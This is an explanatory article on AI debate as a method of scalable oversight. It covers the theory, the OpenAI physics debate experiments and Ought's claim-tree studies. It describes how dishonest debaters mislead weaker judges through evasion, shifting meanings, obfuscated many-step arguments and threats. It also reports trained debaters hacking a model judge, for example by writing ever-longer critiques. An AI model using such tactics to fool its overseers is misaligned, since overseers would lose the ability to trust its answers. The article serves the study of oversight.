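# How accurately human judges decide AI debates, and how the depth and complexity of arguments affect them

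## What the judge decides in an AI debate

AI debate is a method for overseeing AI systems. Two systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes the method with a human judge, though many later experiments use a weaker language model instead. Debate works as oversight only if the judge reliably picks the side that defends the correct answer.

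Developers already train AI systems on human judgement through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a system's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This fails when the raters cannot tell good work from bad. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of people rating computer code when they cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Such raters can only reward code that looks right. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the term scalable oversight for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task. The problem is already real, since AI systems increasingly outperform people in competition mathematics and coding, as *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris,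 Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) points out.

Irving and colleagues introduce debate by considering how people can supervise AI systems as tasks get harder. People can demonstrate some tasks. They cannot perform others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can recognize when they are done well. On still harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point out a flaw, but its criticism might also be wrong, so it has to be open to rebuttal, and the rebuttal may need a reply too. Debate lets this exchange continue until the person can decide.

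### The game

Both debaters see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information as the winner, and the other debater loses.

In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree, so the rules don't force either one to lie. Most experimenters instead assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, which guarantees that the judge hears an argument for a false answer.

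### One claim tree, judged two ways

The arguments about a question form a claim tree: a claim, the subclaims and rebuttals beneath it, their own subclaims and rebuttals, and so on down. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, sketch one for a person choosing a holiday destination. Part of it, slightly reworded, runs like this:

- You should go to Bali, not Alaska.
  - You have no passport.
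    - An expedited passport takes only two weeks.
  - Bali is too hot.
    - You prefer heat to cold.
  - You hate jet lag.
    - Medication can help with that.

This tree has a depth of two because its lowest claims, the three replies, are two levels below the original claim. Each objection and its reply form a subtree. The replies are leaves, which are claims small enough for the judge to assess directly.

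A judge could read all seven statements, decide whether each of the three replies defeats its objection, and then combine those decisions. The case for Bali succeeds only if all three replies hold. This is manageable for a debate about a holiday, but if every claim drew three responses and the tree went down ten levels, it would have 59,049 leaves.

Alternatively, the debaters can choose a path down the tree. The debater for Alaska picks the objection that looks strongest, say the passport. The debater for Bali answers that expedited service takes two weeks. If the Alaska side has nothing to add, the judge rules only on the leaf about whether the passport will arrive in time, and heat and jet lag never come up. In a tree with ten levels, the judge would follow ten moves and still rule on one leaf. A recursive debate is one in which the debaters repeatedly narrow the dispute to one subclaim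 in this way.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Beth Barnes described one debater as holding a tree of arguments in mind while the other moves through it looking for a flawed leaf. If a capable opponent who badly wants to win ends up at a leaf with nothing wrong in it, the rest of the tree is probably sound too, so the judge can decide the whole question from that one leaf. This inference depends on the opponent's ability to find flaws. It fails for obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes as arguments with many steps that are known to be wrong somewhere, although neither debater can say where.

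When ruling on a leaf, the judge must also treat one exposed flaw as decisive, however good the loser's other points were. Irving and colleagues expected some people to find this unnatural. If a debater makes one moving argument and one misleading one, and the opponent refutes only the misleading one, the judge may still side with the moving one. The rule is also hard to apply to conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence, since no single piece has to be strong. As a remedy, they suggested having debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it.

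### What an error-free judge could settle

The theoretical case for debate replaces the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a program can solve the class of problems called P. If a single adviser gives it a proposed solution to check, it can settle problems in the larger class NP. With two opposing advisers, it can settle more problems with each extra turn. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Finding perfect play in a board game with a limit on its length is one such problem.

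The proof is short because the game and the class have the same form. Write *H* for the judge and *q* for the question. The answer to *q* is yes exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

One debater, Alice, has a winning strategy if she has an opening statement such that, whatever her opponent Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge says yes. This is also a standard way of defining PSPACE.

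Irving and colleagues illustrate the result by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. Bob asks her to split the count between the numbers below 50 and the rest. Her two counts must add up to 26, but the true counts are 15 and 10, so at least one of hers is false, and Bob points to it. She then splits that range again. After about seven halvings, they disagree about a single number, and Alice has to maintain, say, that 51 is prime. The judge only needs to check that Alice's counts add up and test whether that one number is prime. For a count of primes up to a billion, about 30 halvings would be enough.

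The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who is, in the paper's words, "limited but free of error". It also lets the theorist choose a judging program to suit the problem, which nobody can do with human judges. In the prime example, suppose the judge is right about every number below 100 except 51, which looks prime but is 3 × 17. Alice can claim 26 primes by including 51 and counting everything else honestly. Bob can challenge only ranges that contain 51, so the dispute ends at 51 and Alice's false total wins every time, even though the judge is right about 99% of the numbers. This happens because the error is systematic, meaning that the judge makes it predictably on some kind of question. If the judge instead erred at random on one number in a hundred, Alice would win about one debate in a hundred.

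Later theory has reduced how much of a debate the judge must read, but the judge must still read that part correctly. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits of a debate that a judge has to inspect. In its protocol, one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a single step as wrong. The judge reads the location and checks that step. For a computation of *s* elementary steps, this takes at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, or about 43 bits for a trillion steps. The paper leaves open whether debates between real language models require anywhere near this little reading.

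### Whether people are good enough judges

For human judges, the proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a false story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs to find only one contradiction. They tried this informally with a picture of a cat or a dog that only the debaters could see, and the honest player usually won. For example, the honest player might say that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and the liar might call it a blade of grass. The honest player can reply that there should then be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, which narrows the dispute to a single pixel that the honest player can reveal.

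"AI Safety via Debate" reports one formal experiment, in which the judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two programs took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the true digit won 88.9% of the time. The program arguing for a false digit had to name it at the start. When it could change its digit during the debate, the true digit won 74.4% of the time. These results are encouraging for the paper's premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and for the rule that debaters commit to their claims early. However, the programs could only reveal real pixels, while debaters who use language can make false statements.

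Judges also bring their own beliefs to a debate. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other may never change the judge's mind. Irving and Askell therefore describe debate as an amplifier. A strong judge can follow arguments they could never have devised, and so reaches better answers than they would alone. A judge who welcomes anything that confirms a prejudice rewards debaters who supply it, and reaches worse answers. On this view, debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. Irving and Askell call this only an intuition. The range of ability between success and failure could be very wide, and the minimum could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

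One of their own informal trials suggests that reasoning power is not the only thing that matters. Two debaters who knew theoretical computer science argued in front of a layperson, who decided in favor of the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never found out. In a second debate, a judge could ask questions throughout, which fixed the problem.

### How experiments score a judge

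Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, so researchers cannot use those questions to measure how often judges are right. They instead use questions with known answers and choose judges who do not know them. Bowman and colleagues describe a general version of this design, called sandwiching, which they took from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. It uses a task that a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and then experts grade the result or researchers check it against an existing answer key.

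The gap in knowledge or skill has to be real, because an experiment is of little use for studying oversight if the judges can already do the task well. In their trial, Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five participants on each of two tasks for doing too well alone. On exam questions, the excluded participant scored 84% and the others 57%. On reading comprehension, the scores were 89% and 49%.

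Researchers create the gap between judge and debaters by hiding a text from the judge, recruiting laypeople to judge specialist questions, or using a weaker model as the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, argue that hiding a text captures only part of the gap there will be between people and very capable AI, because they will also differ in reasoning skill. Irving and Askell add that the wrong answer must be plausible and that the judge must be able to check something. Two debaters who have seen a coin land, for example, cannot usefully argue about it before a judge who will never see it. The debaters also have to be skilled. If the dishonest debaters in an experiment are clumsy, the honest ones will win, but with an advantage that would disappear once the dishonest ones had practiced.

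The basic measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the known answer. With two possible answers, guessing gives 50%. Judges who share a misconception can start below that, so it is more informative to compare debate with unaided judging, where the judge answers without hearing any argument. Some studies instead ask the same judge before and after the debate, including *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

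The other usual comparison is consultancy, in which the judge questions a single AI, or a person playing its part, that argues for one answer. The experimenters assign it the wrong answer half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, with a persuasive expert and no opponent. In their experiment with human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues consider consultancy a weak baseline because a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%. Higher accuracy than unaided judging would be stronger evidence that debate helps.

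Accuracy does not show whether judges know when they are likely to be wrong. Calibration does: it is how closely stated confidence matches the share of correct verdicts. To measure it, researchers group verdicts by confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Michael and colleagues encouraged honest reporting by scoring each judge as

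S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where *p* is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Leaving the length penalty aside, giving the right answer 90% scores −0.15, an even split scores −1, and giving the wrong answer 90% scores −3.3. Even so, the judges were overconfident at the top of the scale. After human debates, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time.

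### From verdicts to rewards

These error rates matter most in training, where each verdict becomes a reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model this way on mathematics problems. The model wrote solutions as Alice and criticised them as Bob. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. Over many updates, training strengthens whatever wins votes. A judge's random errors add noise, but a systematic error is a reliable source of reward, and a debater can learn to win by exploiting it, which is called judge hacking.

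Without Bob, Alice's solutions soon began to get worse even as her reward kept rising. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the share of correct solutions peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% for a model rewarded directly from the answer key. But Bob could hack the judge too. In early runs with no word limit, his critiques kept getting longer, and he won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left Bob less room to explain a real mistake.

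That judge was a model, which can judge as many debates as training requires. People can't judge that many, so Irving and colleagues proposed training a second model to predict human verdicts and having it judge most debates. If it predicts them well, it will reproduce people's systematic errors as well as their good judgement. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) therefore lists as one condition for a safe system that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough across the questions people have to judge.

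## The OpenAI physics debates and obfuscated arguments, 2019 to 2020

In the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving ran debates at OpenAI in which people who understood physics stood in for the AI systems and people who didn't acted as judges. One expert, the honest debater, defended the correct answer, while the dishonest debater defended a clearly worse one. *Writeup*, a February 2020 report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, explains why human experts are a useful test. Physicists who are paid according to how good their answers look to a layperson have the same incentive to give lazy and wrong answers as an AI system trained on laypeople's ratings. Rules that let laypeople get good answers out of human experts might therefore also work for training AI systems.

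### The questions and the 90% target

The team began with a more conventional experiment. Debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, were to judge the transcripts. The researchers planned to compare these verdicts with the judges' answers before reading anything and after reading one explanation, right or wrong. Because the workers rushed, the team switched to very capable, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate. The debates still did not work reliably.

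After that, the team stopped looking for a small statistical benefit. In theory, honesty has a systematic advantage in debate, so the researchers set a target that would show this advantage in practice. Judges should pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. Failures to meet this target are quick to spot, so the researchers could run a few debates among themselves, work out what had gone wrong, change the rules and try again. Working this way meant they did not measure how much debate improved on unaided judging, and their reports give no accuracy rate to compare with the 90% target. The evidence is mainly the dishonest tactics they ran into and the rules they wrote in response.

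Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require an understanding of concepts but little calculation. In one, the reader has to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the bubble weighs almost nothing.) The team wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong, that the debaters understood thoroughly, and that no single argument could settle. They had trouble with a question about slinkies because videos showed what happens but none of the debaters could explain why. Other questions turned out to be ambiguous, which the debaters discovered when they prepared the dishonest case and found it quite reasonable.

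Finding suitable judges was also difficult. By late 2020 the team was screening them with a short test. Candidates had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, which showed that they could think carefully but did not already know the subject.

### Evasion, and the move to structured rounds

In free-text debates, dishonest debaters could avoid the weak parts of their case. In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the ice were denser in some places than in others. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question about density. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. Dishonest debaters also did well when they chose how to approach the problem. They could break it down in a misleading way and then make claims that were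 each true but together led to the wrong answer.

A more careful reader would not necessarily have done better. Barnes pointed out on AXRP that when two physicists accuse each other of making a mistake, a layperson cannot tell which accusation to pursue.

The team responded with a structured form of recursive debate. In each round, both debaters simultaneously write an argument of two to four claims and at most 250 characters, including the statement they are defending. Each then has another 250 characters for objections to the other's argument. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections against them, and one challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. This continues until no challenged objections remain or the debate reaches its depth limit. The judge then decides who won the final round, using the earlier ones only for context. To make the test harder, the team let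 the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

The judge was also told to assume that one debater was completely honest. The judge could therefore treat anything both debaters accepted as true, and rule against a debater if there was clear evidence that they had lied. This is easier than weighing one whole case against the other, but it works only if judges follow the instructions. Barnes told AXRP that the team had assumed they would, in both its experiments and its theory. A debater might persuade the judge to ignore the instructions, for example by threatening the judge with terrible suffering for choosing the other side.

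### Ambiguity and cross-examination

Short rounds made another tactic more effective. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that X is true, that X implies Y, and that Y is therefore true. If X is ambiguous, the debater may be able to defend the first claim, when challenged, with a meaning of X that is true but does not imply Y, and the second with a meaning that implies Y but is false.

In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, the dishonest debater used "the iceberg" in two senses. The debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the total displacement need not rise. If it means the ice and the air together, a rise in its displacement would make the water spill over, but its displacement does not rise. A judge who sees only one part of the argument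 may not notice the change of meaning. The honest debater could try to explain it within the character limit, but this did not reliably work.

Barnes first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but this was impractical because there was no limit to what an opponent might ask. Christiano discussed the problem with Chelsea Voss, who suggested putting the question to a version of the debater with no knowledge of what had happened since the original statement. This idea became cross-examination, in which the system saves a copy of an AI debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant and quote the answer to the judge. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the opponent is attacking, so it cannot choose the meaning that best avoids the attack.

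In the iceberg debate, the honest debater could ask whether "the iceberg" included the air. If the copy said no, the honest debater would attack the step from the iceberg's displacement to the spilling water. If it said yes, they would attack the claim that the displacement increases. The rules also let debaters repeat a question about ten times, which would expose a contradiction if the answers differed.

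People cannot be copied, so the team devised substitutes for cross-examination. In one, after an unexpected answer, both debaters return to the round in which the disputed statement appeared and replay the debate from there. This relies on good faith, since a losing debater could keep asking to go back. In another, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate helps check the answer. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, though these substitutes only approximate it.

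In theory, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time. Arguments about such problems can be far too long for a judge to read, and even their intermediate steps can be too large to describe in full. Cross-examination lets the honest debater establish the opponent's commitments one detail at a time. Like the PSPACE result, this result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

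### Misleading truths and uncertain claims

A dishonest debater can also make claims that are all true but do not support the conclusion, which leaves an honest debater who has to attack one of the claims with nothing to attack. The team therefore let the honest debater choose, in every round, to debate which answer the round's claims supported instead. The team also stopped asking judges whether claims were true, because some claims, such as "the king of France is bald", have no clear truth value. Judges instead decided which of two answers to a question was better.

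Claims about probabilities needed a separate rule. Suppose an event has a 98% chance of happening, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater who gave the actual outcome the higher probability wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano replaced this rule with one that scores each debater by the logarithm of the probability they gave the outcome. Relative to the honest debater, the dishonest one gains log₂(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.03 bits, when the event happens and loses log₂(0.02/0.0001), or about 7.6 bits, when it does not. The honest debater scores about 0.12 bits more on average, so debaters who maximize their expected score have a reason to report their real uncertainty.

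### What happens after a sub-debate

Under the 2019 rules, whoever won the final round won the whole debate. If the debaters were arguing about X and disagreed about Y, they moved on to Y, and the verdict on Y decided the debate. This left the judge little to decide, but a debater who had made an indefensible claim about X could still win the debate by winning the argument about Y.

In 2020 the team worked on rules under which the debaters return to X after finishing with Y. They can then make new arguments, or one of them may concede. A debater who made an indefensible claim about X is eventually penalized for it, in addition to whatever they gained or lost in the debate about Y. In the iceberg case, a dishonest debater who lost the argument about displacement would have to go back to the original question and either concede or find another reason to think that the water spills over.

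Both approaches depend on someone choosing the right disagreement to pursue. The judge would be guessing, but a debater may know where the flaw is. The team considered letting a randomly picked debater choose, but a dishonest debater could then keep returning to the same question and prevent the debate from ever reaching a leaf. They therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score for each choice. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can do this several times, because exposing it will more than make up for the lost points. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument never finds a flaw and just loses points. If neither debater is willing to give up points, the debate ends.

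By August 2020 the team was ready to have outsiders look for flaws in the debate rules. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes asked for people who knew physics well and were good at deception to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. Judges would have five minutes and rule only on the final round. If the outsiders found no problems, the team expected to recruit more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

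### Trees without a bottom

Another worry was that a dishonest debater could exploit the depth limit by never reaching claims the judge could check. The debater could support P with Q, Q with R and R with P, in a loop too long for the debate to cover, or support every claim with a new one indefinitely. Either way, the debater could answer each challenge with another claim, and the debate would reach its limit before the judge saw anything clearly false.

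The reply to this worry is that the judge should accept a claim at the depth limit only if its support is evident, not just because nobody has refuted it. If the last argument is "X because of Y and Z", then Y, Z and the step from them to X must all be evident. Otherwise the judge should answer "I don't know, but I suspect X" rather than "definitely X", and that uncertainty carries back up the tree. Suppose the limit is six levels and the correct answer has a tree of depth four that ends in evident claims. The honest debater can always reach one of those claims, while a debater with a circular argument reaches the limit with a claim that still needs support, so the correct answer wins.

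This protects only answers with a shallow enough tree. Debaters may know something that they could explain to a person only through arguments deeper than the limit, and then the rules give them no reason to be honest about it. Cross-examination could help in principle. Each debater would commit to a whole tree at the start, and the other would point to its weakest claim or to a branch that never ends. But for very large trees, this again requires debaters with unlimited computing power.

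The essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* tries to defend debate without relying on such trees. Factored cognition is the idea that a hard question can be broken down into pieces small enough for a person to judge. Under the usual payoffs, if every argument has some persuasive rebuttal, even a dishonest one, the winner may be whoever speaks last. The essay proposes different payoffs, under which a debater who has been refuted does better to concede. One response is that the usual payoffs are enough as long as the dishonest side runs out of rebuttals before the debate ends, since the honest side then gets the last word.

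### Arguments that nobody can fault

The rules can also fail on an argument that stays well within the limit, if neither debater can find what is wrong with it. Barnes ran into this while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. Barnes was confident that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Barnes could not find the mistake in an argument for the wrong answer, which was based on Bernoulli's principle that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. A judge might have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it was simpler, but recursive debate is meant to avoid having judges weigh two whole arguments against each other.

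In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano described this as the obfuscated arguments problem. In their opening example, two debaters argue over whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater applies a test that can show a number has factors without finding them. To prove that the test works, the honest debater claims that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test is always right about such numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are no prime factors below some number X and none above it, so there are none at all. The dishonest debater picks X so that neither claim looks more doubtful than the other.

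The honest debater knows that the dishonest argument is wrong but not which claim to challenge. A debater who could always find the false claim could factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the proof of the test contains a mistake they can't locate. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. Failing to find a mistake in the proof is therefore good evidence that there isn't one. The problem is more serious when the debaters cannot show the judge such a difference in difficulty.

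### A hundred steps with one mistake

Suppose the dishonest debater gives an argument with 100 steps, exactly one of which is wrong. The conclusion follows only if every step is right. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. If the honest debater picks a step at random, the chance of finding the mistake is 1 in 100. Otherwise the judge looks at a sound step, and the dishonest debater wins if the last round decides the debate.

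Splitting the argument in half does not help, because the honest debater has to guess which half contains the mistake. When Bob challenged Alice's count of the primes below 100, he knew which of her two smaller counts was wrong. Here, after about seven guesses, the chance of having reached the mistake is still about 1 in 100. The judge would have to check 90 of the 100 steps to have a 90% chance of finding it.

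The honest debater could truthfully tell the judge that any given step is 99% likely to be sound but one of them must be wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument with 100 steps. Suppose the judge initially thinks an argument is equally likely to have no mistakes or one. After checking a random step and finding it sound, the judge should put the chance of no mistakes at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99), or about 50.3%, which is barely higher than before. Obfuscated arguments will win if the judge insists that the objector point to a mistake, but correct arguments of the same length will lose if the judge accepts the objection that there must be a mistake somewhere.

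Letting debaters state probabilities does not solve this problem. Barnes and Christiano drew partial trees for honest arguments about physics. With less than half of each tree filled in, there were already around 30 claims, and the largest disagreement about any leaf was between roughly 100% and 96%. If 30 independent steps each have a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 29%. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have to be at least 99% sure of a single leaf, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

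### How to build one

Barnes and Christiano also describe how to make such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were correct, and that has about a 50% chance of being true even though the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies their answer, and defends each of these two claims by repeating the process.

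Logic gives an exact version. Let F be the false claim, and let A, B and C be statements that each have a 50% chance of being true. The debater supports F with "A" and "A implies F", and then supports each of those with two further claims:

1. B implies A.
2. If B implies A, then A.
3. C implies that A implies F.
4. If C implies that A implies F, then A implies F.

Exactly one of these four leaves is false, and which one it is depends on facts that the debaters do not know:

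| Is A true? | What else matters | False leaf |
|---|---|---|
| No | B is true | 1 |
| No | B is false | 2 |
| Yes | C is true | 3 |
| Yes | C is false | 4 |

Each leaf therefore has a 75% chance of being true. Every further level doubles the number of leaves, but still only one is false. After seven levels there are 128 leaves, and each has a more than 99% chance of being true.

Judges cannot reject all long, complicated arguments, because honest arguments are often long and complicated too. An expert may know an answer through concepts and intuitions built up over many similar problems. To convince a layperson, the expert has to replace those shortcuts with many small steps, and may not be able to find a mistake in those steps easily. Barnes told AXRP that an argument about mechanics might look suspicious because it tracks forces where conservation of energy would be simpler. But it is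 hard to prove to a judge that this is suspicious, and Barnes would not have known what a suspicious argument looked like in quantum physics.

### Which arguments a judge can still trust

Checking steps at random works if the argument is short, or if its conclusion can be false only when many of the steps are. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, she has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support, so checking one of her supporting papers at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding an error. If she instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single wrongly counted paper could change the result, and a random check might have only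 a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. Later repairs, including the one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), depend on arguments being stable, meaning that a few false steps can't make the conclusion false.

For other arguments, debate loses much of its theoretical advantage. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, judges can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. For these conclusions, a single debater could write a proof short enough for a polynomial-time checker, which may use random choices, to verify. Debate may then be mostly unnecessary, because the debaters could write out their arguments in full and a model trained to imitate human judgement could check every step.

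It is unclear how often obfuscated arguments would come up in practice. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct one for every physics question they had studied, including questions about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. But they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the mistakes, and Barnes told AXRP that the team had "eyeballed" the arguments before moving on to other work. Barnes wanted someone to test whether people can tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones, but did not think a failure to produce convincing ones would settle the question. People rarely argue this way, while an AI trained to win debates could become very good at it. The honest debaters may also have used poor tactics. For example, they might have been able to use several independent lines of evidence, so that their arguments did not depend on every step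 being right. The team did not compare shallow and deep debates on the same questions, so its work does not show how quickly judges' accuracy falls as a claim tree grows.

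## Two experiments that varied depth: claim trees and critiques of critiques

In January 2020, the nonprofit research organization Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, an experiment that compared shallow and deep arguments for the same claims. People judged small pieces of arguments about film reviews, and Ought combined their verdicts. Five years later, researchers in China tested a different kind of depth. People judged answers to exam questions, other people judged those judgements, and so on for up to three levels.

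### Why Ought showed each person one step

Evans (2020) explains in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* that the work is meant to find out when people can solve a complex problem together if each of them sees very little of it. Whether a group can check an argument too long for any one person to take in depends on whether people can reliably judge one step without seeing the rest. If they can, larger groups can check longer arguments.

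Ought had already tried this with full question-and-answer trees. *What we do and why* (2019) describes a judge who has to find out what a music critic thought of an album but can read at most 650 characters. Two experts, one honest and one malicious, have read the whole review and give rival answers. The judge can ask them up to six questions. Each question also gets two rival answers, and a new judge chooses between them in the same way, until some judge can decide without asking more questions. The experts can argue however they like, but they can't misquote the review.

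These trees were hard to finish. In one, 22 people worked on 195 assignments covering 42 subquestions over more than two months without answering the original question. Ought then tried a version in which the two experts agreed to explore a single path, much as in recursive debate. It also concluded that several people should judge each step and vote, because even skilled participants sometimes misread a question. It then decided to start again with very small trees.

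### Trees of depth 0, 1 and 2

For each tree in the 2020 experiment, an expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false, and then had to support it with evidence in either case. A different expert chose quotes from the review as rebuttals. Each claim came in three versions:

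- At depth 0, judges saw only the claim.
- At depth 1, they saw the claim, quotes supporting it and quotes against it.
- At depth 2, the expert supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotes, and the rebutter supplied quotes against each step.

A depth-2 tree had about four steps on average, and different people judged them. One person saw the original claim with its subclaims and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Another saw a single subclaim with the quotes for and against it, and estimated how likely the subclaim was. Neither saw the review or the other steps. Ought had too few participants to limit each person to one step per tree, so it asked people whether they had picked up information from other steps and discarded the judgements of those who had.

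The analysis covers 2,722 judgements across 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. Each step had at least four human judges, and steps at depths 1 and 2 had about seven on average.

Ought combined the judgements using two settings, a percentile and a threshold. A step passed if the chosen percentile of the judges' estimates was above the threshold. For example, if four people rated a step at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile was 17.5%, and the step passed if the threshold was lower than that. A low percentile gave more weight to the most sceptical judges. The whole tree passed only if every step did, a rule that Ought called "weakest-link".

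### Accuracy at each depth

Ought cared most about not accepting false claims. After seeing the data, it looked for the settings at each depth that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true.

| Depth | Percentile and threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd, 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 30th, 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
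| 2 | 1st, 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

(The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, the full set that Ought created, and not to the 49 it said it analyzed.)

Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 51%, so the evidence helped people at depths 1 and 2. They were not relying on what they already knew about the films, since they were right about only 20 of the 51 claims when Ought asked them to guess from the claim alone.

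The advantage of depth 2 over depth 1 is much less certain. Judges reached 34 correct verdicts out of 49 at depth 2 and 33 out of 51 at depth 1, and Ought did not claim that the difference was significant. Judges of the top step at depth 2 could read up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals, while judges at depth 1 had 200 of each. The extra text could account for a small lead, although some of it was a standard template.

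The depth-2 result also depends heavily on the settings. The 1st percentile is almost the lowest estimate, so a single sceptic could get a tree with about 32 judgements rejected. When Ought used the median and a threshold of 75% instead, accuracy fell to 55%. Few combinations of settings did well, because people who saw the same step often gave very different estimates.

### How errors accumulate across steps

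Even fairly good judges can do badly on a long chain. Suppose an argument has five steps, the judges must get every one right, and they have a 0.9 chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. The chance that they get all five right is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

With ten steps, the chance of getting them all right is 35%. To get all five steps right 90% of the time, the judges would need to be right about 98% of the time on each.

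Under the weakest-link rule, these errors make judges much more likely to reject a true claim than to accept a false one. A true claim with five sound steps passes only if the judges accept all five, so they wrongly reject it 41% of the time. A false claim with one bad step and four sound ones passes only if the judges accept every step, and the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 7%. Each added sound step makes the judges more likely to reject a claim, whether it is true or false. Ought's depth-2 results show a similar pattern, with 14 of 24 true claims rejected and one of 25 false claims accepted, although Ought had also chosen cautious settings. If training used verdicts like these as rewards, an honest debater would lose reward just for giving a longer argument.

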